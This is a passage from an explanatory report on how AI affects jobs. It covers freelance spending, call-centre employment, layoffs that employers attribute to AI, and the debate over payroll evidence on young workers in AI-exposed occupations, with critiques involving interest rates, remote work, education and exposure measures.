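The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the quarter effect removes changes common to all of them, such as a recession. Stevens estimated the model separately for freelance spending and AI spending. The levels in the table below are invented, but the differences in the last column match Stevens's estimates for the third quarter of 2025.

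| Share of spending | Heaviest users of freelancers | Lightest users | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance marketplaces | 20% to 4% | 1% to 0% | −15 points |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% to 3.0% | 0% to 2.2% | +0.8 points |

Stevens then divided the extra AI spending by the extra fall in freelance spending. In the main result, the heaviest users spent $0.03 more on AI for every $1 less they spent on freelancers. In the middle group, the next heaviest users, the freelance share fell by 2 percentage points and the ratio was $0.30. That group's result is statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens suggests that the true figure lies between $0.03 and $0.30.

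### Why three cents is not the price of the work

The published figures don't quite agree. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, and rounding can't bring that down to $0.03. Stevens also describes the saving as 20 to 25 times, which implies $0.04 to $0.05, while $0.03 would mean about 33 times. The $0.03 may come from the simulations Stevens ran to find the margin of error, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

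A larger problem is that a temporary rise in freelance spending could put a firm in the top group. Suppose a firm normally spends 5 percent of its budget on freelancers but spent 25 percent in early 2022 because it was rebuilding its website. Stevens would count it as a heavy user, and its share would fall by 20 points once the website was finished, with or without AI. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If 10 of the 15 points would have disappeared anyway, the ratio rises from $0.05 to $0.16.

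The middle group's results suggest that something like this happened. Its ratio was $0.30 and its freelance share fell by 2 points, so its AI share rose by about 0.6 points. The top group's AI share rose only slightly more, by 0.8 points, but its freelance share fell more than seven times as far. The top group's ratio is therefore low mainly because its freelance spending fell so much, and AI was not necessarily cheaper for those firms.

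The top group also spent significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so its freelance share was already falling before ChatGPT was released. Stevens acknowledges this earlier decline but notes that the later one was much larger and lasted.

The design also leaves out most AI spending. In the invented example, the heaviest users' AI share rose by 3 points, but the ratio counts only the 0.8 points by which they outspent the lightest users. If all 3 points went to replacing freelancers, the cost would be about $0.19 per dollar saved. AI purchases from Google, Microsoft or Meta would add to the total, but Stevens could not reliably identify them. The data also exclude the cost of engineers hired to build and maintain AI systems.

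Even a perfect estimate of the change in spending would not measure how much AI changes the cost of the same output, because it leaves out employees' time and changes in output. Suppose a firm stops paying a freelancer $1,000 a month for articles and spends $50 more a month on AI. Counting only those payments, it saves 95 percent. But if an employee who costs $45 an hour spends six hours a month prompting the model and correcting its drafts, the articles cost $320 a month. If the firm also publishes half as many, the original number would cost $640 at that rate, a saving of 36 percent. Some firms may also have cut spending on freelancers by giving the work to their own staff or dropping it.

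Stevens has stronger evidence for the direction of the change than for its price. The firms that used freelancers most adopted AI earlier than other firms and spent more on it, as one would expect if AI was taking over some of the freelancers' work.

### Spending on AI and hiring employees

A fall in freelance work doesn't necessarily mean that firms use less human labour overall. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp's payment data for 21,559 American firms to employment records that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. Over the two years after firms began paying for AI, headcount at those that spent the most per employee rose 10.2 percent compared with similar firms that had not yet started. Headcount at firms that spent less did not change detectably.

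The study can't show that AI caused the hiring, because firms that bought AI were already growing faster and the gains were concentrated in the information sector. Spending on AI was also small. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* (2026) reports that the heaviest spenders paid an average of $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months, or about $400 a year. Freelance spending may also have fallen because growing firms hired employees for work they used to send out.

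Averages can also hide large cuts at individual firms. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, cited AI as a reason for laying off 40 percent of its staff, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*.

### Which freelance work declined

Job posts on the marketplaces show what work firms bought, while Ramp's records show only how much each firm paid a marketplace. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, collected 1.39 million posts from a large global platform between July 2021 and July 2023 and grouped them by the skills employers asked for. They compared writing, software and engineering jobs, which they considered prone to automation, with data entry, audio and video jobs, which they called manual-intensive.

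Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone jobs had fallen 21 percent relative to posts for manual-intensive jobs. Posts for writing jobs fell most, by 30 percent, followed by those for software and web development (21 percent) and engineering (10 percent). After the release of image generators such as Midjourney, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell 17 percent relative to those for manual-intensive jobs. Posts also fell more for the kinds of work that people more often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

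These percentages depend on the comparison group, which included some jobs that have since lost share and others that have gained it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, reports that data entry and transcription lost share on Upwork between early 2025 and early 2026, while video and animation gained. The 21 percent is too low if AI was already replacing data entry in 2023, but too high as a measure of lost work if clients were moving money from articles to videos.

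Later research separates skills that AI can replace from those it complements. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent relative to the trend expected without ChatGPT. According to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the same study found that demand for machine-learning programming rose 24 percent and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled. Chatbot work started from a small base, so tripling it would not necessarily make up for the lost writing jobs. A copywriter also can't easily become a machine-learning programmer. However, Stevens notes that Liu, Xu and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped some freelancers move into programming tasks.

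Experience protected freelancers unevenly. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for novices fell in general, but Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations were hurt more than others, according to a table of research in Liu, Xu and colleagues' *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023). Both can be true, because clients may prefer experienced people for work that still needs a person but place less value on a good reputation for work that a model does well enough.

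Chin and colleagues tested for substitution more broadly. They sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories of work and checked whether categories more common on ChatGPT than on Upwork had lost share of Upwork's job posts between 2023 and 2025. Of 63 categories, 43 were either relatively common on ChatGPT and lost share, or relatively uncommon and gained it. One might expect about half to do so by chance. Posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.

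The other 20 categories did not fit the pattern. Fourteen lost share even though people seldom used ChatGPT for them, and six gained share even though people used it heavily. In the year to early 2026, web development's share fell by 2 points while mobile development's rose by 2.3. Both consist largely of writing code, so AI's ability to write code can't explain the difference by itself. Shares also can't show whether freelance work as a whole grew.

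Some of the new demand is for work on AI itself, such as connecting a model to a company's software or correcting what it produces. These projects were bigger than others, but freelancers were hardly better paid for their time. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets for AI-related projects were 52 percent higher than for other projects in the same category and month. On hourly contracts, clients bought 41 percent more hours but offered only about 1.5 percent more per hour. OpenAI and Upwork both have a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI and freelancers complement each other, though the decline in writing work is not a favourable finding for Upwork.

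### Call centres

Companies also often outsource customer service, which language models can partly take over. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The eight most recent quarterly readings were each lower than a year earlier, the only such declines among the 70 readings since 2009.

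Figures from the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of this work, seem to contradict this. The country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry association says the industry added about 60,000 workers that year, or roughly 3 percent.

The Philippine total also includes information technology and other business services, so call centres could shrink while the industry grows. Some call-centre work may also have moved to the Philippines from rich countries, where Revelio Labs found that the decline began, and this could account for both sets of figures. AI could help that work move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when technology lowers language barriers.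 An American agent could then lose a job to a person in Manila whose work is complemented by AI.

Low wages abroad also give firms less reason to replace workers there with AI. The industry newsletter *CX Talent Outpacing Broader Job Market...Why?* quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that an AI call-centre agent costs $92 a day and a human agent $90. At those costs, a firm would save nothing by switching to AI, though one that pays American wages could save a good deal. The estimate is secondhand, and AI prices change quickly.

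In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7 percent, from 2.859 million in 2023 to 2.753 million, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The magazine puts annual staff turnover at 30 to 45 percent. At 30 percent turnover, a contact centre with 100 agents can therefore shrink by 5 percent in a year without dismissing anyone, by hiring 25 replacements instead of 30.

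### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The totals below come from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), and the figures for May and for November 2025 come from CME Group (2026) and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

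| Period | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose 160 percent from the first eleven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, while cuts for all other reasons fell by about half. The 142,393 AI-attributed cuts in 2026 equal about 0.09 percent of American nonfarm jobs. The monthly count is erratic because a few large employers can dominate it. May and November together account for more than 40 percent of the year's AI total.

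Procter & Gamble, a consumer products company based in Ohio, probably explains much of the November figure. It said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and it named AI as one of its reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Ohio had 15,790, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those are Procter & Gamble's, the November figure largely reflects one company's plan for the next four years rather than a sudden national wave of AI layoffs. The company could still change that plan.

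According to the same newsletter that quotes the Goldman Sachs estimate, the Swedish payments company Klarna replaced about 700 customer service agents with AI, but its chief executive later admitted that the job cuts had gone too far and the company began to rehire. Challenger's count of announced cuts can overstate lasting job losses because it does not shrink when an employer rehires, though rehiring doesn't mean that the AI failed at everything.

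Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in layoffs. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford economists, gives overhiring during the pandemic as one likely cause of recent layoffs. Telling investors that AI has made workers unnecessary sounds better than admitting to overhiring. Some firms may also cut staff to free up money for AI, which does not necessarily mean they have found a machine that can do the work.

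Other employers may understate AI's part in layoffs, because citing it can alarm the remaining staff and attract political criticism. A larger problem is that Challenger's count omits work that ends without a layoff. It leaves out merged roles and avoided hiring, where human resources executives say AI's effects are more evident, according to the Stanford brief. It also leaves out freelancers who stop getting jobs and foreign call centres that lose a contract.

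Managers' headcount forecasts include jobs left unfilled as well as layoffs. Executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) expected AI to reduce their headcount by 1.2 percent over three years. Finance chiefs in the Richmond Fed's *AI survey* expected a reduction of less than 0.4 percent in 2026, with cuts at large firms and slight growth at small ones. A 0.4 percent reduction across all private employers would be about 550,000 jobs, nearly four times the number of cuts employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of the year.

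## What payroll data show about office jobs

Payroll records cover employees, whom freelance spending data leave out, and show job losses, including those that employers don't announce. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use such records to look for effects of AI on the office jobs that language models could change most. They find no widespread loss of jobs, but a growing gap in employment among workers aged 22 to 25. Other economists dispute how much of that gap AI explains.

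### The payroll sample

The study follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. This prevents new ADP clients from looking like job growth, but it leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they include those firms. Large firms and manufacturers make up a larger share of the sample than of the economy as a whole.

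Occupations are ranked by exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had the language model GPT-4 judge each task in the O*NET database. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. Software development and customer service rank high, while cleaning and manual labour rank low.

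Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. It also rose in the most exposed fifth of occupations, by about 4 percent, so there was no overall fall in employment to attribute to AI.

### Where the 19 percent gap comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

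The 19 percent gap is the fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs relative to the rest, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Of every 100 young people in the sample in November 2022, about 57 worked in the two most exposed fifths and 43 in the rest. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, so total employment of the age group had fallen by only 2 percent. Growth in less exposed jobs widens the gap just as losses in exposed jobs do. For example, the gap grows if a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer becomes a nurse instead, even though nobody is out of work.

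Even so, job gains in other occupations did not fully offset the losses among young people in the sample. Their total employment fell, while employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11 percent among workers aged 35 to 40.

The gap has widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. People still quote figures of 13 and 16 percent from earlier versions of the study, but those came from a different method, which compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm. If a bank stops hiring altogether, that method treats the freeze as specific to the bank and measures only any extra fall in exposed jobs. The newer within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, warn that these estimates have become more sensitive to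 technical choices.

### Less hiring rather than more departures

Since 2022, the share of young workers leaving their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so departures can't explain the gap in employment between them. Hiring has slowed more in the exposed occupations, which can explain the gap.

A firm can employ fewer people in this age group without layoffs, as a contact centre with high turnover can, by not replacing everyone who leaves or turns 26. The people affected are those it would otherwise have hired, and they may never know whether AI played a part.

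A general hiring slowdown can have the same effect, even if AI plays no part. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, imagine a profession with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If nobody is hired or laid off for a year, the 22-to-25 age group shrinks by 25 percent, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

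Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the rate at which workers age out of the youngest group hardly changed. They also find a similar gap between exposed and less exposed jobs among those that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. In these groups, both kinds of job depend on new entrants to a more similar degree, so a general slowdown should have affected them more equally.

### Handing over a task or getting help with it

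If AI is replacing entry-level workers, their employment should fall most in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Anthropic's Claude model by whether users hand over a whole task or use Claude to complement their own work.

In occupations where the share of tasks handed over to AI was one standard deviation above average, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less than in occupations with an average share. The difference was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero above 50. Complementary use of AI was not significantly associated with young people's employment, but it was associated with 2.4 points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

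Young workers fared worst in the occupations where people hand tasks to AI. This is the study's best evidence of labour-cost substitution, because a general downturn would not obviously produce that pattern. But the index describes how Claude's users work, and the employers that cut hiring may not use Claude. The study also includes no case of a firm buying software and then leaving a junior post empty.

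Employers seem to have adjusted the number of people they hire rather than what they pay. Base pay, including starting pay for young recruits, followed similar trends in jobs more and less exposed to AI. The records exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations, so they may not show some changes in pay.

### What happens when education is taken into account

Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so something that hurt graduates in general could look like an effect of AI. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, holding other occupational characteristics constant. The estimates below are for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms tracked since 2018. They differ slightly from the 19 percent figure because they are percentage-point differences between only the top and bottom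 fifths.

| Characteristic held constant | Gap in employment growth | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8.0 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | ±9.0 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points | ±10.4 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11.2 |

Controlling for education cuts the gap roughly in half, and with all three controls the gap is no longer statistically significant. The final estimate is compatible with anything from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point gain. With firms tracked only since 2021, the gap shrinks further, from 19.3 to 5.1 points.

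The smaller figure is better if graduates suffered from something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But holding education constant may also remove part of the effect of AI. Language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, so the share of graduates in an occupation may partly measure how much of its work AI can do. Education and exposure to AI are also hard to separate statistically, since graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

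Education is unlikely to fully explain why young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, employment of young people still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed. Where more than 70 percent have a degree, young people's employment fell in general, and exposure made less difference. Employment of young graduates therefore seems to have fallen partly for reasons that exposure scores don't measure.

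### Interest rates and the fall before ChatGPT

The timing counts against an explanation based on AI alone. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who both work for Google, analysed 238 million American job postings. Postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, and then fell sharply. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates around the time of the peak.

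They also doubt that firms could have replaced junior staff so quickly. By June 2023, almost half of the eventual fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened. OpenAI had released the interface for building ChatGPT into other software only that March, and it did not release a version for companies with stricter privacy needs until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large firms even planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

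Postings for junior and senior jobs fell at about the same rate, which fits a general hiring slowdown better than the replacement of junior staff. Postings in occupations exposed to AI had also fallen more than those in other occupations in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. Google's employees have an interest in the question because the company sells AI, but the dates are easy to check.

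Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, find the same timing in unemployment insurance records. They measured unemployment risk by dividing the number of people claiming benefits in each broad occupation by the number employed in it. Risk is normally much lower in AI-exposed occupations, but the gap began to shrink in early 2022. Risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Once the researchers allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, exposure after November 2022 added almost no explanatory power.

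Benefit records miss most people looking for their first job, who usually can't claim, so Frank and colleagues also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier classes had, and the difference appeared before ChatGPT was released. This finding challenges the AI explanation more directly because it concerns the same kind of workers as the payroll gap.

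The payroll data show an earlier decline. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, as office work held up better in the pandemic. This relative employment then fell by 30 points. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, bringing relative employment back near its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and the other 17 came later.

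Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal should have ended once normal levels were reached. The gap also kept growing after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. Their direct test for interest rates is weaker than it appears in the table, because it measures how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries such as construction. It could miss the effect of higher rates on a software company that depends on investors.

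Interest rates therefore explain the start of the decline well but its continuation into 2026 poorly. SIEPR similarly suggests that other causes may have mattered more around 2022 and that AI became a more plausible cause by 2024, when more firms were using better models.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that AI could affect can also be done from home. A manager may find it harder to train and supervise a beginner who works remotely, which gives the firm a reason to hire someone with experience instead. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this explanation with records of 243 million new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

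Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Each measure on its own predicted a fall in junior workers' share of new hires. By 2025 the share was about 5 percentage points lower in occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure. When they included both measures in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

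Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with the ADP records, and AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of hires. They also found slower employment growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, including bank tellers and receptionists, so remote work can't fully explain the slowdown in those jobs.

The studies may disagree because Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and classify jobs by seniority, while the Stanford study uses payroll data and groups workers by age. A 30-year-old who changes career can count as a junior hire in the first study and an experienced worker in the second. Remote work and generative AI may also reinforce each other's effects, since firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later.

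### Government records and national surveys

The Stanford results come only from ADP's clients, so they need checking against other data. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that link employers to their workers. It measures exposure by industry and state, so a programmer and a cleaner at the same software firm count as equally exposed.

In the most exposed fifth of these local industries, statistically adjusted employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it was stable in less exposed industries. The drop in hiring was immediate and accounted for most of the decline. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by the number of young employees, had largely recovered by early 2025, but that was because there were fewer young employees. If a firm with 100 young employees hires 30 a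 year, its hiring rate is 30 percent. With 88 young employees, it needs to hire only about 26 to have the same rate.

Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment. A full quarter of the 12 percent figure is 3 points, which would leave about 9 for other causes, including AI and remote work. Some of Tucker's tests show that trends began to diverge around the start of the pandemic. The results support the direction of the ADP findings and the importance of hiring, but they don't isolate the effect of AI.

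The American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young people grew 2.2 percentage points more slowly in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, a difference within the margin of error. The ADP gap over a comparable period was 13.2 points.

Most of this disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In the survey, young people's employment in these sectors grew about 25 points faster in exposed occupations, while in ADP's records it grew about 7 points more slowly. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely, showing gaps of 21 and 23 points. Some young office workers may have found jobs with schools, hospitals or government agencies outside the ADP sample. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey also explain part of the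 difference.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in Anthropic's *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30 percent who had no exposure. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The gap between the two groups has hardly changed since late 2022.

They then counted how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which this age group entered the most exposed occupations has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level, relative to unexposed occupations. The result is barely statistically significant, and there was no similar fall among older workers. Young people who didn't enter these occupations may have stayed in another job or gone back to college, so they wouldn't necessarily be counted as unemployed.

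### Layoffs in California

Slower hiring doesn't rule out layoffs in particular groups. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) tracked claims by the occupation that people enter when they apply for unemployment benefits. They found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations through May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8 percent in 2017 to 2019.

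Claims among people with bachelor's degrees in exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from highly exposed occupations also rose in technology industries and in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The peak came too early for AI to be a convincing main cause, and technology companies were then laying off people they had hired during the pandemic. The later claims are harder to explain that way. To test whether AI layoffs would show up in the records, Hyman and colleagues looked at six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. Claims rose sharply in the week of each layoff, and roughly 58 percent of the affected workers filed claims within ten weeks. Large layoffs therefore do show up in the records, but the employers could still be wrong that AI was the cause.

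The findings are compatible with the absence of extra departures in the ADP data, because Hyman and colleagues study workers of all ages in one state, while the ADP result is national and mainly concerns young people, who are often ineligible for benefits. The data on California's graduates are some of the best evidence that experienced office workers may also be losing jobs, though not that AI is the reason.

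### Firms and workers that use AI

Exposure scores don't measure adoption, so comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not is a more direct way to study substitution. Lambert and Schindler summarise such a comparison by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), who identified adopters by searching job advertisements for roles devoted to integrating generative AI. Junior employment declined at firms that advertised such roles, and the decline came from reduced hiring rather than departures or promotions.

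This makes AI a more plausible cause, but firms that advertise for AI specialists are unusual. They may already have been moving towards a smaller, more experienced workforce. The method also misses firms that buy ready-made AI software and can install it without a specialist.

Denmark has more direct data on who uses AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to government records of earnings and hours. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that the study found almost exactly zero effect on earnings or hours, and no change in job creation or losses at workplaces that adopted AI. Employment of early-career workers did fall in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of adopters with other workplaces indicated that AI wasn't the cause.

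A second round of Danish data, cited by Frank and colleagues, shows that chatbot use is nearly universal at workplaces that support it but has no measurable effect on earnings. Most of this use may help workers do their jobs rather than replace them. The data are strong evidence that chatbots can spread widely without reducing the pay of people who already have jobs. They are less informative about American firms that rebuild a whole process around AI and then need fewer recruits.

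### How the choice of exposure measure changes the results

Researchers don't agree on which occupations are exposed to AI. Massenkoff and McCrory report that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but their measure based on use of Claude covers only 33 percent. Brookings points out that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do and low on current use. A study that measures exposure by use could therefore put those clerks in the comparison group, while one that measures it by capability would count them as exposed.

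Even scores based on AI's capabilities depend on a judgement about how to count tasks that need software not yet built. Suppose AI alone could speed up 20 percent of an accountant's tasks, and another 60 percent would also need software that connects it to company records. Giving the second group half weight, as Eloundou and colleagues do, makes the accountant's exposure 50 percent. Giving it no weight makes it 20 percent, and full weight makes it 80 percent. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, built a newer index and found that whether it counts more or fewer workers as exposed than the older scores depends on this weight. They argue that no data can settle the right weight.

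Scores based on actual use have a different problem, because an AI company's customers don't resemble the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of American employment but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business use. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested how much this matters by changing the source of the usage data while keeping the employment data and method the same.

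A typical increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points when exposure was measured with the earliest consumer data from Claude, and of 0.22 points with the latest data. With data from Claude's business customers, it was associated with a rise in employment. Yin and Ogut then adjusted the usage data to match the occupations of the American workforce. This reduced the estimated effect by 93 percent for Claude, to a level indistinguishable from zero, and by 42 percent for Microsoft's Copilot.

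This criticism applies less to the main ADP result, which uses capability scores. With five other exposure measures, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find that employment of young people in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent. But their evidence that jobs declined where people hand tasks over to AI relies on data from Claude's users. That finding held up with later releases of the Claude data, but those releases also draw on Anthropic's customers.

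Exposure measures can agree and still share an error. If several measures all rank graduate desk jobs as highly exposed, results based on any of them will also reflect anything else that affected those jobs after 2022.

### Experienced workers, new entrants and total employment

There is little sign that firms have replaced experienced office workers on a large scale. In the ADP sample, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent between late 2022 and June 2026. Employment would have fallen if firms had been shrinking their experienced staff by not replacing people who left. AI may still have taken over some of these workers' tasks while their employers kept them for the rest. The evidence is less certain for workers aged 26 to 30. Their employment grew 4.8 points more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed,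 but the margin of error includes zero.

The evidence of substitution is stronger for new entrants. Payrolls, government records and household surveys all suggest that young people are entering exposed occupations less often, and the gap in the payroll data is still growing. AI probably explains some of it, particularly since 2024, but no study gives a reliable figure for how much. Controlling for education leaves a gap of 9.1 points, and Tucker's allowance for monetary policy leaves 9 points, but these adjustments remove different influences and neither removes all of them.

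An effect of this size on young people would be hard to see in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the entire difference between an 11 percent fall and a 10 percent rise, it would have reduced employment in the sample by at most about 1.2 percent.

The national figures show no larger effect. SIEPR calculates that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes a comparison of the same industries across states, in which the more exposed local industries made gains. Yale's Budget Lab tracked how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. Brookings reports that the pace has been about the same as after the arrival of office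 computers and the commercial internet, and has not accelerated since ChatGPT's release. According to Money (2025), the changes the lab found began before ChatGPT was in wide use.

These national surveys can rule out mass unemployment among office workers so far, but not the loss of a few hundred thousand jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method would detect a rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point among the most exposed quarter of workers. The country has about 159 million nonfarm jobs, so a rise of that size would mean roughly 400,000 people out of work, nearly three times the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026.

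## Which occupations bear the effects

Between 2015 and 2025, manufacturers cut 244,000 production jobs and added 358,000 in management and in business and financial operations, according to International Business Times' *American Factories Are Hiring Again. But The Jobs They're Offering Are Changing* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of Labor Department data. The data probably come from the BLS's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a survey of employers that uses the same job groups. The survey's production group includes assemblers, machine operators and inspectors, but not the people who move goods around a plant or repair its machines, so the 244,000 is not a full count of the jobs lost on factory floors.

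The shift continued in 2026. Between May and August, the number of production and nonsupervisory workers fell by 13,000 while total factory employment rose by 43,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Manufacturing* statistics page from that September.

The Congressional Research Service (2015) had warned that even if higher output created factory jobs, few would be the routine production jobs that people with little schooling used to get. In one small example, Swift Coat, a Phoenix company that makes glass coatings for satellites, plans to hire two or three people by the end of 2026, all with engineering degrees.

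Automation is only one possible reason for the shift in a manufacturer's mix of jobs, since moving assembly abroad or staffing it through an agency has the same effect.

### Why some factory jobs shrink faster than others

Manufacturers employed 241,490 machinists in 2025, 23 percent fewer than in Bureau of Labor Statistics figures archived in December 2018. The number of inspectors and testers rose 13 percent, from 339,500 to 382,920. Employment of production helpers, who do tasks such as loading machines and carrying materials, fell by more than half between 2014 and 2024, according to the Manufacturers Alliance.

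The BLS doesn't design its occupational survey to track changes over time, so these comparisons are rough. Part of the decline in machinists may also reflect changes in job titles, because the survey counts operators of computer-controlled machine tools separately.

The growth in the number of inspectors is surprising, since inspection is one of the main uses of AI in factories. Too few plants may have adopted AI inspection widely enough to affect employment, or customers may be demanding more testing. The employment figures can't show which explanation is right, but they are evidence that inspection jobs are not disappearing so far.

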